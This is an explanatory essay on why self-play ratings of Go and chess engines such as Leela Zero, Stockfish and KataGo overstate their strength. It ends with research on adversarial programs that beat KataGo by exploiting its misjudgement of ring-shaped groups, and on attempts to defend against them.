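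Evidence from both projects suggests that Leela Zero's rating inflation had more than one cause. Lucky results in gate matches could have produced most or all of it, but ELF's ratings show that self-play ratings can inflate without a gate. Shared weaknesses may have further widened the gap between Leela Zero's self-play ratings and its results against ELF v0, but none of these tests measures their effect separately.

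### Real progress on an inflated scale

Leela Zero did become much stronger. Between early May and late August 2018 its score against ELF v0 rose from about 7% to 30%, and in Vargo's match the newer network clearly beat the older one.

Wu later rated Leela Zero's networks using games chosen for that purpose. He took roughly every fifth network from 30 to 225 and played about 45 games between every pair fewer than 35 versions apart. He also included ELF's final network, which played against Leela Zero and his own program, KataGo. The last several Leela Zero networks rated well above ELF's final network.

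Part of that lead came from network size. Leela Zero's final networks had 40 blocks of layers and ELF's had 20, but Wu gave both the same number of search steps per move. A larger network needs more computation for each step, so the comparison favoured Leela Zero. KataGo's training also included a gate, which required a candidate network to win 100 of 200 games. Wu calculated KataGo's ratings from separate matches, so a candidate that passed by luck gained no rating points from those games.

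### SAI's panel and its graph of pairings

The SAI project adapted Leela Zero's software to smaller boards. In the 7×7 experiments that produced cycles, Morandin and colleagues found that promotions continued for as long as the program ran, even after the style of play had stopped changing. Pascutto co-authored their paper.

The researchers first tried playing all the networks against one another and fitting their ratings together. This took far more games and predicted match results only slightly better. They then chose a fixed panel of 15 networks of varied strength from earlier Leela Zero training runs on the 7×7 board. Each new network played 100 games against each member of the panel, which gave it a profile of 15 win rates.

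Principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighted sum that varies most across the networks, reduced the profile to a single score. The weights ran from 0.001 for very weak panel members to 0.62 for the strongest, so a win against a very weak opponent counted for almost nothing. The score included only games in which the new network played White, because White wins with perfect play at the chosen komi, and networks that had mastered White's side began to play erratically as Black in search of an impossible win.

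The panel score agreed well with ratings from the full tournament and took much less computation, since a new network needed 1,500 games no matter how many others the project had trained. Because the panel stayed the same, a lucky result could raise one network's score but not the scores of its successors. However, the panel could not reveal a weakness that all its members shared with the new network, and the researchers knew of no other AI programs for 7×7 Go to add.

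They thought the cycles were mainly a peculiarity of the 7×7 board. They noted that tests on the full board, against fixed opponents and much older networks, had shown that Leela Zero did get stronger.

For 9×9 Go, Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019) went back to Elo ratings in *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays with handicap*, because other researchers could not easily reproduce or compare scores from a private panel. To link the networks, they matched each one against those 1, 2, 3, 6, 8 and 12 generations away. One in four also played a slowly changing panel of 16, and one in three played its counterpart from a second training run. Each pairing had at least 30 games, and the team fitted all the ratings together.

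The researchers used 13,000 pairings, whereas a full tournament among 1,000 networks would have needed 499,500. Pairing new networks with older ones limits how much luck accumulates in the ratings, because a new network's rating must fit several results at once. But the newest networks have no successors to play, and the last ones in the second run still looked overrated. The researchers thought this might be because those networks had played mostly weaker opponents.

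Elo ratings from such a web are also hard to compare between projects. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* presents its Elo scores only as supplementary information, although it fixes a public baseline program's rating at 1,000. A fair comparison with earlier papers would have required the same opponents, and those papers had not published full details of their tournaments.

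## Leela Chess Zero and Stockfish: self-tests checked against other engines

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) applies Leela Zero's method to chess, again using self-play games generated on volunteers' computers. Its developers dropped the gate, so every new network replaced the previous one even if it lost their match. Lucky promotions could therefore no longer inflate the rating. But the project still rated each network only by a match against its predecessor, and added the rating difference, positive or negative, to a running total.

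### How errors build up in a chain of matches

Borrmann simulated this method with matches of 450 games and a draw rate of 40%. If wins and losses are equally common, the standard deviation of one game's score is √(0.6 × 0.5²) = 0.387. Dividing by √450 gives a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points in the average score. Near an even score, one percentage point equals about 7 rating points, so each match has a standard error of about 13 rating points.

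Errors from separate matches partly cancel, so the total error grows with the square root of the number of matches. Over 100 networks it is 12.7 × √100 = 127 points. If each network were 1 point stronger than the last, the total rating should rise by 100 points, but about one time in five the measured total would fall. Borrmann asked the project to remove the graph of the latest 100 networks from its front page because it confused people.

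Unlike the luck that accumulates at a gate, this noise can hide real progress as easily as it can create the appearance of progress.

In a reply to Borrmann, MathAndreas proposed playing every new network against one fixed reference network. The error in each rating then stays near 13 points. The rating difference between any two networks has an error of about 18 points (12.7 × √2), whether they are neighbours or 100 networks apart.

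The reference has to change occasionally, because a lopsided score gives a less precise rating. MathAndreas suggested choosing a new reference whenever the gap grew too large, and rating each one against older references and conventional chess engines. If the project changed its reference every 20 networks, five matches would link the first network to the hundredth, with an error of about 28 points. Playing more games in those matches would reduce that error further.

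### The decline from network 253

In spring 2018 Leela's rating began to swing widely, starting with network 253. The developers investigated and concluded in Leela Chess Zero's *Large Elo fluctuations starting from ID253* (2018) that the main cause was overfitting, where a network learns its training examples too closely and does worse on new positions.

The developers calculated that training used each position about 14 times on average, though they thought once, or slightly less, would be ideal. Volunteers played about 160,000 games a day, with about 135 positions in each, which made 21.6 million new positions a day. The project trained about six networks a day on 51.2 million positions each, for a daily total of 307.2 million.

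They had also found a bug that made the playing program ignore the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move, although the training data included it. A release around network 271 fixed the bug, but after a brief jump the rating kept falling. Around network 287 the developers reduced the weight that training gave to errors in predicting a game's winner, and the rating immediately began to rise. They took this as evidence that overfitting mattered more than the bug. Training graphs and an analysis of the networks' judgements of positions also supported this diagnosis, so it did not rest on the self-play rating alone.

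The rating was a poor measure of how far the networks had declined. Albert Silver, a contributor to the forum thread *LCZero* (2018), played three networks against each other in hundreds of games, with one minute per player plus one second per move.

| Network | Project's running total | Albert Silver's direct games |
|---|---|---|
| 223 | 0 | 0 |
| 253 | +241 | −8 |
| 303 | +311 | −57 |

On the project's graph, network 303 was 311 points stronger than network 223. In direct games it was 57 points weaker.

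Noise alone is unlikely to explain the 368-point gap between the two results. If the project's matches had about 450 games each, a chain of 80 matches would have an error of about 114 points. By network 253, where the trouble supposedly began, the chain was already about 250 points too high, compared with an expected error of about 70. Shared weaknesses cannot explain the gap either, since both columns come from games within the lineage.

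Part of the difference may come from how the two kinds of match begin. A contributor posting as jkiliani explained that the project's matches did not use an opening book, which is a prepared list of starting moves. The program chose some of its moves at random, mostly in the opening, favouring those its search had examined most. A network that had learned to avoid a bad opening would therefore benefit in the project's matches, but not in a test where a book chose the opening.

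Kai Laskos, who tested Leela with a book of balanced three-move openings from grandmaster play, replied that a strong program should play well from all of them. His objection is reasonable for a program that people use to analyse any position, though testing from a book leaves out some opening knowledge. That knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the difference. Albert Silver watched the games and saw network 303 repeatedly ignore attacks on its own king while evaluating its position as better.

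Laskos had also been testing Leela against a conventional engine. In early May, earlier in the thread *LCZero* (2018), he reported that network 261 was stronger than network 227 by barely more than the margin of error. Later that month, the project's graph showed a gain of 130 points between two of his test dates, but his own tests showed no gain.

He also tested networks 227 and 258 on puzzles. The later network solved more of the opening positions that test long-term judgement (111 of 200, up from 98) but fewer of the tactical ones (110 of 300, down from 120). Another contributor objected that Leela needs the previous eight moves as input and plays badly from a bare position. The missing moves would lower both networks' scores, though not necessarily by the same amount. If the changes are real, they show a trade-off between skills.

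The developers decided against going back to an earlier network. Instead, they planned to wait for 100,000 to 500,000 new games before training each new one, a wait of about half a day to three days at the existing rate.

### Leela against weaker engines

MathAndreas's proposal relied on conventional engines for the outside ratings. These engines use alpha-beta search, which skips lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. But Leela's rating against them differed between strong and weak opponents, so a single number could not describe it.

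In *Leela doesn't obey well the Elo curve set by regular engines*, Laskos played one Leela network against four groups of three engines in September 2018, with 72 games against each group. The ratings in the third column come from the usual Elo formula.

| Opponents' average rating | Leela's score | Leela's implied rating | Rating with 1,000 in place of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,380 | 41.7% | 3,322 | 3,234 |
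| 3,069 | 59.7% | 3,137 | 3,240 |
| 2,855 | 70.8% | 3,009 | 3,240 |
| 2,274 | 92.4% | 2,707 | 3,356 |

The weaker the opposition, the lower Leela's rating. A program rated 3,322 should score 99.8% against engines rated 2,274, and Leela scored 92.4%.

Branko Radovanović, another forum member, suggested as an explanation that Leela's sudden tactical blunders could lower its rating more against weak engines than against strong ones. Crashes have the same effect in a stronger form, since an engine that crashes in 20% of its games loses at least 20% of them even to the weakest opponent. Christopher Whittington had found a similar pattern in a tournament, where Leela lost at most two games to each of seven opponents, almost regardless of their strength.

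Laskos found that his first three results agreed if he replaced the 400 in the Elo formula with 1,000:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/1000))

The last column of the table applies this formula. Laskos printed ratings about 100 points higher for the first three groups. This was apparently a mistake, since the prediction he then made for the fourth group fits the lower figures. He predicted a lead of 380 ± 80 points on the usual scale and measured 433 ± 138. The new formula therefore passed a real test, but the wide margins of error make that test imprecise.

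By this estimate, a measured gap between Leela and a conventional engine corresponds to a gap 2.5 times as large between two conventional engines. Laskos suggested that the same might be true of AlphaZero, whose 100-point lead over Stockfish 8 would then correspond to 250 points, but he had no AlphaZero games to check this with.

A change of opponents could also raise or lower Leela's rating without any change in its play. In *Leela Chess Zero Rating List (CCRL Estimate)*, AlwaysHasIt reduced this problem by testing each network against the conventional engines closest to it in strength, usually over 150 games. The list gives these estimates next to the project's self-play ratings.

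| Networks | Average self-play rating | Average outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Five from 41350 to 41500 | 3,040 | 3,430 |
| Five from 42450 to 42700 | 3,247 | 3,471 |
| Gain | 207 | 41 |

The self-play gain is about five times the outside gain, close to the ratio in Uberdude's comparison of Leela Zero with ELF. Averaging five networks at each end helps because AlwaysHasIt put the error between two networks at about 20 points. Using network 42700 alone would have made Leela look stronger, since it had the highest estimate of any Leela network listed.

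Self-play inflation may account for only part of that factor. If Leela's gains against conventional engines were still compressed by the factor of 2.5 that Laskos had estimated for an older network, the 41 points would correspond to about 100, and the self-play gain would be inflated by a factor of two.

### How Stockfish tests a change

Stockfish is an open-source alpha-beta engine that volunteers improve through small changes, called patches, one at a time. Since 2013 they have tested patches with Fishtest, which spreads the test games over many people's computers.

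A patched version plays against the current version of Stockfish, so this test also takes place within the lineage. Like Leela Zero's gate, Fishtest uses a sequential test. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* describes it as a choice between two hypotheses, which in the simplest case are that the patch makes no difference and that it makes the engine stronger. A patch that passes usually has to pass again with more thinking time per move.

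Fishtest scores games in pairs. The two versions play the same opening twice, swapping colours, so the patch can score 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 points per pair. If the opening is so good for White that White wins both games, the pair ends 1–1 and favours neither version. Counting the games separately would treat those two results as extra noise, so the paired method needs fewer games.

The selection effect that inflated Leela Zero's rating also occurs in Stockfish's testing. Stockfish's developers warn that the estimated gains of accepted patches are biased upwards, and that the estimates are unbiased only if failed patches are included. They also advise contributors to stop after four or five attempts at the same idea, because each new attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

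Stockfish avoids most of the damage by not adding these estimates together. From time to time, the project measures the total gain afresh by playing the current version against a fixed earlier release. The result is typically smaller than the sum of the estimates for the individual patches. A useless patch can get into the engine by passing its own test through luck, but that luck cannot raise the result of the later test. The difference between two such tests has an error of only 2 or 3 points.

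Outside testers use the same design. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20251223-2042* (2025) comes from a series in which an independent site plays each new Stockfish build 20,000 times against Stockfish 14. The site has switched to Stockfish 15 for its most recent tests, so even a fixed opponent eventually needs replacing.

A large enough tournament can also remove nearly all the noise from an internal rating scale. For the forum thread *SF Progression since Fishtest inception*, a tester played 57 versions of Stockfish against one another, with 100 games per pair and 159,600 games in all. Ratings rose 462 points from Stockfish 2.3.1 to Stockfish 8, with an error of 6 to 8 points for each version. Because only Stockfish versions took part, the tournament did not measure how much of that gain carried over to other engines.

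One step, from Stockfish 7 to Stockfish 8, can be checked roughly. Stockfish 8 was about 90 points stronger in that tournament and 60 points stronger on AlwaysHasIt's list, which uses the scale of an independent rating list. However, the tournament gave each engine one processor thread, while the list's ratings for these versions are for four processors.

### The independent lists

That independent scale comes from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), where volunteers rate many developers' engines together. *Stockfish 15 64-bit 1CPU and 4CPU Gauntlets for CCRL 40/15* (Banks, 2022) reports that 25 testers had run 1,394,344 games by 3,092 programs for the slower of CCRL's main lists. That list is called 40/15 because its time limit is 40 moves in 15 minutes.

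Because the testers own different computers, they adjust the thinking time to match one reference processor. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (15th August)* reports that in 2026 they still do this by timing Stockfish 10, an old engine, on each machine as a fixed measure of the hardware's speed.

In August 2022 Ed Schröder, who wrote the chess engine Rebel, noticed that recent Stockfish versions had almost the same CCRL rating. In *The Stockfish ELO problem*, he compared CCRL with CEGT, another independent group.

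| List | Processors | Stockfish 13 | Stockfish 14 | Stockfish 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCRL, 40 moves in 15 minutes | 4 | 3,536 | 3,537 | 3,538 |
| CEGT, 40 moves in 20 minutes | 1 | 3,563 | 3,575 | 3,592 |
| CCRL, 40 moves in 2 minutes | 1 | 3,624 | 3,650 | 3,691 |
| CEGT, 40 moves in 2 minutes | 1 | 3,600 | 3,646 | 3,645 |

The gain from version 13 to version 15 ranges from 2 points on CCRL's slow list to 67 on its fast one.

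In the project's own tests, Stockfish 15 gained 36.69 points over an earlier version on one processor core and 26.09 on eight, with a balanced set of openings, according to a post quoted in *Stockfish 15 is ready* (2022). The post did not name the earlier version. If it was Stockfish 14, the one-core result is close to the 41-point gain on CCRL's fast list. If it was the intermediate release, 14.1, the gain on that list is only 12 points.

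Schröder then played Stockfish 13, 14, 14.1 and 15 against one another at several speeds. On one processor, at his fastest setting, version 15 scored 61.7% and version 13 scored 35.7%, a gap of roughly 135 rating points. With 20 processors and eight times the thinking time, they scored 53.7% and 47.3%, a gap of roughly 35 points. In that run, 91.7% of games were draws, and version 15 lost none.

Only the computing power behind each move had changed, and all four players belonged to the same lineage. If a self-test gain is four times as large as the gain on a slow rating list, the difference may therefore have nothing to do with self-testing. Schröder advised the Stockfish team to work on how the engine uses extra time, because two versions of the rival engine Komodo stayed about 60 points apart as the time increased. A contributor posting as Sopel replied that a perfect engine would gain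 nothing from extra time, so gaining little from it could be a sign of strength.

A contributor to *CCRL 40/15, 40/2 and FRC lists updated (17th September 2022)* (Banks, 2022) gave further reasons for the flat ratings on the slow list, including balanced openings, few games and loosely organised testing. John Kominek recalculated part of the list for *The Stockfish ELO problem* (2022) and found a margin of error of about 14 points for Stockfish 15 on four processors, so a real gain of 10 or 15 points between versions could easily go unnoticed.

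### Relatives in the outside pool

Andrew Grant, who develops the engine Ethereal, distrusted the lists for a different reason. He told Schröder that the engines did not all face the same opponents, and that too many of the top opponents were close relatives of Stockfish. The list included SugaR, ShashChess and Fat Fritz 2, all built on Stockfish's code. A rating against such a pool depends partly on how well an engine plays against Stockfish, so CCRL is only partly outside Stockfish's lineage.

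Dietrich Kappe, another engine developer, asked for evidence from games that Fat Fritz 2 played like Stockfish. Grant answered that shared code was better evidence than a comparison of games. Neither measured how much the related engines changed any engine's rating.

Kominek's recalculation addressed Grant's complaint about unequal opponents. He kept only the 14 engines that both Stockfish 15 and Komodo Dragon 3.1 had played, plus the games between those two. On one processor, Stockfish was 3.7 points ahead in the recalculated ratings but 31 points ahead in their direct games. On four processors, its leads were 9.3 and 22 points.

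Kominek's explanation was that Komodo beat weak engines more reliably, while Stockfish did better against strong ones. This is plausible but not firmly established, because the direct matches were short, with 56 games on one processor and 32 on four. Stockfish also played 52 games against its relative SugaR, winning one and drawing 51. Results like that make two engines' ratings nearly equal but give little evidence of how strong either engine is.

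*Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List* reports a later test by Schröder in which Stockfish 15 scored 37.1% over 3,000 games against Stockfish 18. That puts Stockfish 18 about 92 points ahead after three major releases. The Stockfish 18 announcement gives a gain of up to 46 points for the last of those releases alone, and the Stockfish 19 announcement gives a further gain of up to 44. These are maximum figures, and the size of a gain depends heavily on the openings.

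### Openings that make a gain look larger

Strong engines nearly always draw when they start from a balanced position. Pohl, an engine tester, ran 1,000 games from balanced openings between Stockfish 16 and Torch 1, an engine from another developer. Stockfish won 64, lost 20 and drew 916, a lead of only 15 Elo points. With a different set of balanced openings, the lead was 24 points.

Pohl therefore collected openings from human games that give White a clear advantage. From a position close to the border between a win and a draw, the stronger engine can win with White and then draw with Black. A pair of games that would have ended 1–1 from a balanced opening now ends 1.5–0.5. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework*, Pohl announced that Stockfish had adopted his set for testing patches, and he expected the draw rate there to fall from about 90% to about 50%.

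These openings also enlarge the measured gain. *Stockfish 16 vs Stockfish 15.1* (Kaufman, 2023) reports two matches of 1,000 games between the two versions, played at the same time limit. Stockfish 16 led by 45 points with Pohl's unbalanced openings and by 11.5 with a standard balanced set. Kaufman expected the smaller figure to shrink further with more processors or more time, and wrote that "Elo gains only have meaning now with the details specified."

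The unbalanced set is better for detecting a small improvement, but the balanced set is closer to an ordinary game between two engines, so neither figure is the true gain. Even if an improvement carries over fully to outside opponents, an unbalanced self-test can easily show a gain four times as large as the gain on a balanced outside list.

Fishtest handles part of this by setting its pass marks in normalized Elo, which divides an engine's advantage by the noise in the results. According to Stockfish's documentation, the expected length of a test then no longer depends on the draw rate or the opening set. Normalized Elo makes tests comparable in how easily they can detect a difference, but a patch may still help more in some kinds of position than in others.

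Stockfish's developers warn that patches are more likely to pass if they suit the openings used in the test, and may do worse when the openings change. In a comment quoted in *Question, how do you define balanced opening, unbalanced opening, advantageous opening*, a Stockfish maintainer called the move to unbalanced openings a success overall, but mentioned a recent case where the balanced and unbalanced sets gave quite different ratings.

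This bias makes it hard to compare opening sets fairly. Playing the current Stockfish against an older version favors the current set, because the project selected its recent patches with that set. The developers instead recommend playing one version against itself with unequal thinking time. The true handicap is then the same for each set, and the better set is the one that shows it more clearly. One developer had good results with 60,000 games and a 30% difference in time.

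Openings can also be too unbalanced. *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions* describes a test of one of the sets in which one copy of Stockfish searched twice as many positions as the other. The copy that searched more scored 64.7%, a lead of 105 Elo points, but in about a quarter of the 500 openings even this advantage did not produce a 1.5–0.5 result. A normal patch is worth only 0.5 to 2 points, so the critique argues that those openings would hardly ever reveal its effect.

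### When self-testing understates a gain

A self-test can also come out too low for reasons other than draws. In *Issue with self play testing*, CRoberson described changing the chess engine Ares to recognise a certain kind of attack on the king. The new version beat the old one by 28 points because it launched attacks that the old version did not detect in advance.

The change should also have helped Ares defend against such attacks. But the old version never attacked that way, so the games did not test the new version's defence. CRoberson thought the true gain might be twice as large.

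Other engine developers replied that self-testing usually overstates a gain. One of them, posting as Evert, argued that an outside opponent might recognize attacks that the old version of Ares missed, so the new attacks would win fewer points against it. Both arguments can be right about the same patch, because against an opponent programmed to recognize the attack, Ares gains less from attacking than the self-test showed and more from defending. The 28-point figure could be too high or too low, depending on which effect is larger, and CRoberson had not yet measured the change against other engines.

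A patch that only repaired the defence would gain nothing in a self-test if no earlier version made the attack, and Fishtest would probably reject it even if it helped greatly against other engines. Daniel José, who develops the engine Andscacs, tested every change against both his previous version and Stockfish, and often found that a change helped against one and hurt against the other.

### Ties to human ratings

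A rating list can rank engines without any human games, but it needs them to make its numbers comparable with human ratings. The Swedish chess computer association (SSDF) worked on this comparison early in its list's history. Kominek recalled that it used games in which Swedish club players, rated about 1500 to 2200, played against mostly dedicated chess computers, but he was relying on memory and could not find the association's notes.

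Games between people and engines calibrate the rating scale only near the level at which they were played. If later games against people show that the whole list is too high, its maintainers can subtract the same amount from every rating, but that does not correct a scale on which the gaps between ratings are too large.

Kominek also pointed to a newer list by Marco Meloni, who tied its scale to human-computer matches, including games that Schröder's Rebel played in the 1990s. To keep conditions comparable, Meloni gives modern engines about as much computation as a 1990s Pentium could do at the tournament pace of 40 moves in two hours. On a current computer that takes just over two minutes.

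New human games cannot extend such a scale to today's engines. Stockfish's developers explain in *Frequently Asked Questions* that people can no longer get the draws or wins needed for a rating, and that a reliable measurement takes tens of thousands of games. Pohl (2026) no longer compares engine ratings with human ones. He rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3,854 on his own list and calls the unit "Celo", for computer Elo, so that nobody mistakes it for a human rating.

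## KataGo: a careful rating that missed an exploitable weakness

Like today's chess engines, the Go program KataGo is too strong to rate through ordinary games against people, so its developers rate its networks by playing them against one another. Their method avoids most of the errors that inflated Leela Zero's rating. But researchers later trained a program that beat KataGo in almost every game despite playing at beginner level, and KataGo's ratings had given no indication that this was possible.

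### Two million rating games

KataGo's public training run began in November 2020. By November 2026, according to KataGo's website, volunteers had uploaded about 106 million training games and another 2,137,478 games played only to rate the 958 networks.

This design removes several of the faults that affected Leela Zero. The project does not add up the results of promotion matches, so lucky results cannot accumulate from one network to the next. The developers also have each network play a variety of others to avoid rock-paper-scissors cycles, so a network that beats its predecessor but loses to older networks gets a lower rating.

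More games and more varied opponents cannot reveal a weakness that all the networks share. The developers warn on the website that the ratings "might still be mildly inflated due to only playing other KataGo nets".

The ratings also depend on how the project limits thinking time. Volunteers' computers differ in speed, so both networks in a rating game get the same number of visits, or search steps, per move. This favours larger, slower networks, as it did in Wu's comparison of Leela Zero with ELF. The developers estimate that doubling a network's speed is worth 150 to 250 points. A network rated 200 points above another but half as fast may therefore be no stronger on the same computer.

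### From KataGo's scale to human ratings

KataGo's rating scale sets random play at zero, so it cannot show whether KataGo is stronger than the best human players. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) estimated how the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time compared with top human players. The paper started from ELF OpenGo, which had beaten professionals, and linked it to KataGo through a series of comparisons. The human ratings come from Rémi Coulom's site of ratings for professional players.

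| Player | Change from the row above | Estimated rating | Basis for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked human | – | 3,845 | Games between professionals |
| ELF prototype, 80,000 visits | +400 | 4,245 | Assumed lead over the top human |
| Final ELF network, 80,000 visits | +150 | 4,395 | ELF team's tests |
| Older KataGo network, 80,000 visits | 0 | 4,395 | Comparison at 1,600 visits |
| Older KataGo network, 1,600 visits | −834 | 3,561 | KataGo's internal ratings, extrapolated |
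| Newer KataGo network, no search | −823 | 2,738 | 27 wins in 3,200 games against the row above |
| Newer KataGo network, 512 visits | +1,762 | 4,500 | KataGo's internal ratings |

By this estimate, the network without search plays like a weak professional, and with 512 visits it is 655 points above the best human.

Wang and colleagues say that adding the changes together assumes transitivity at every step after the first. They also assume that KataGo's advantage over ELF at 1,600 visits stays the same at 80,000. KataGo's networks gain similar amounts from extra search, but that pattern also comes from games within the lineage.

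The first step is an assumption too. ELF's 20–0 record against professionals shows with 95% confidence only that its true win rate was above 83%, which corresponds to a lead of more than 277 points. Its four opponents ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world, so their average level was below the top player's. Like AlphaGo Master's 60 wins, the record sets no upper limit on the lead. The 150 points for the final ELF network are also uncertain, because its 60% score against the prototype, described earlier, corresponds to only 70 points.

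Stretched ratings within KataGo's lineage would affect the final figure less than the table suggests. The calculation subtracts 1,657 points and then adds 1,762, so the errors nearly cancel if the stretch is the same in both directions. If all of those gaps were 20% too large, the rating without search would rise from 2,738 to about 3,014, but the rating at 512 visits would fall only to about 4,482. The claim that KataGo with search is superhuman therefore depends mainly on ELF's results against people.

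Games on KGS give a separate check on the network without search. Bots running a slightly weaker version of the network ranked 31st, 32nd and 35th on the server, close to people among Europe's top 100 players. Wang and colleagues advise caution about these rankings, because people may concentrate less online or cheat with programs, and can play the same bot repeatedly until they find its weaknesses.

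A similar calculation for a copy of AlphaZero shows how much the choice of anchor can matter. Nobody had tested that copy against people, so Wang and colleagues estimated its human rating through older programs. The estimate was 3,174 when they started from GnuGo, and 3,419 or 3,813 when they started from Pachi, depending on how much search Pachi used. The lowest figure would put AlphaZero among the world's top 300 players, and the highest would put it almost level with the best. These estimates involved adding rating gaps as large as 2,099 points.

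### Training a program to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues then trained adversaries, programs meant only to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against a fixed KataGo network rather than itself, and learned only from its own moves in those games. Its network started with random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40.

The adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. It used the network to predict KataGo's replies when searching ahead. A random player would never have beaten the finished KataGo, so training began against early KataGo networks and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

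The first adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. It had learned to reach positions where KataGo passed too early, ending the game while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules in use. The researchers fixed this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing until it had nothing useful left to play. The adversary then lost every game, and the fixed KataGo was almost as strong as the original.

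They repeated the training against the fixed version, gradually raising its search from one visit to 131,072. The new adversary found a different weakness.

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None, with the passing fix | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the passing fix | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, original version | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits, original version | 50 | 82% |
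| 10 million visits, original version | 50 | 72% |

The 95.7% figure comes from 1,007 wins in 1,052 games. The last result is less precise, with a 95% interval from about 58% to 84%, but it was measured against a KataGo that would need over an hour per move on a good home computer. The adversary used only 600 visits per move.

Training the adversary took as much computing as one V100 graphics processor does in 2,223 days, about 14% of the researchers' estimate for KataGo's network. The share is 10% under a later estimate of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version of the adversary had already won 94% of its games with about half as much computing.

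By the Elo formula, a 95.7% score would put the adversary 540 points above KataGo and more than 1,000 points above the best human. Yet a Go novice on the research team beat it. The adversary also played more than 2,300 public games on KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. So the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. KataGo's varied opponents were meant to guard against cycles like this, but the adversary and the human players were outside the rating pool.

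Other Go programs also have the weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF. Those rates are low, but a normal player at the adversary's level would have no realistic chance of winning any.

People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, learned it from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against someone else's KataGo bot on KGS. He also won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, a head start that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Other players used the attack to beat ELF, Leela Zero, SAI and the Chinese program FineArt.

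### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A group with few liberties and no way to gain more is in danger, even if it is large.

The adversary starts by placing a small group that looks lost. KataGo surrounds it with a ring of connected stones. Over the next hundred moves or so, the adversary slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could easily save its stones, often by capturing the small group inside, but it plays elsewhere. Its estimated chance of winning usually stays above 99% until shortly before the ring is captured, sometimes until one move before. KataGo then loses so many stones that it loses the game. Pelrine's analysis suggests that someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move.

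Wu suggested an explanation. The network estimates how safe a group is by passing information from stone to stone. In a ring, that information can travel round the circle without the network detecting that it has returned to its starting point. The network may then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe.

Experiments with altered positions support part of this explanation. The researchers broke the ring by changing a stone or two where this made little or no difference to the score or the best move. KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically. This shows that the ring shape causes the mistake, but not that the network counts liberties twice.

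More search helps only up to a point. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of ten positions where it had made a losing move with 1,600. Those positions came from games against an earlier adversary. The final adversary, which had trained against deeper search, set up captures that took longer to play out. In five games that the final adversary won, the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits at its last chance to save the game, and it chose a losing move each time.

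Large rings are rare in normal play, so KataGo's networks seldom needed to evaluate one correctly in their rating games. When one did appear, the opponent was likely to misevaluate it too.

### Three attempts at a defence

The KataGo project tried to remove the weakness through training. From December 2022, about 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions Wu had hand-picked to teach the networks about rings. Five months later, the original adversary lost all 400 of its games against a new KataGo network using 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo using 4,096 visits.

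*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later KataGo networks and two other defences. In one of these two, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, alternating for nine rounds.

In the other, they changed the type of network. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional networks mostly combined information from nearby points. The team trained a vision transformer, which can combine information from distant parts of the board in a single layer. If the convolutional design caused the mistake, the transformer should have avoided it.

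| Defended network | Estimated human-scale rating | New adversary's win rate | Adversary's training compute, as a share of the network's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 3,951 at 64 visits | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3,967 at 64 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 5,017 at 4,096 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
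| Vision transformer | 3,974 at 65,536 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

The ratings in different rows are not directly comparable because the amounts of search differ. They also all start from the 2,738 estimate for KataGo without search, so they share its uncertainty.

Each row shows an adversary that attacked rings, but the December 2023 network had another weakness. A separate adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits by getting KataGo to give up two stones needlessly. A rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped KataGo from recapturing. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%, and the other adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. The researchers then trained another ring adversary, which produced the results in the second row.

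The nine-round defence lowered KataGo's rating by about 107 points at 4,096 visits. After each round, KataGo usually beat the adversary it had just trained against and all the earlier ones, as long as it had at least 16 visits, but it remained weak against the next adversary. Over the nine rounds, the attack used about 18 times as much compute as the defence, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could learn from.

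Games against humans give the transformer's rating some support. The transformer ranked as high as ninth on KGS and won two of three games against professionals. It lost the third mainly because it misplayed a complicated opening that early versions of KataGo had also misplayed.

Even so, the transformer misjudged rings. In one position on an 11×11 board, Black was winning, but the transformer put White's chance of winning at 80%. When the researchers swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate fell to 2%. The adversary that beat the transformer was built from the original adversary, so its training used more computing in total than the transformer's. The extra training alone took 409 processor-days, compared with 563 for the transformer.

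This result shows that a network can have the weakness without convolution. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause, because a network that plays only opponents like itself is unlikely to explore positions that both sides misjudge. They did not test another training method, so this remains a hypothesis. They also cite a program that combines convolution with a transformer and handles known ring positions better than a similar convolutional network, though not perfectly.

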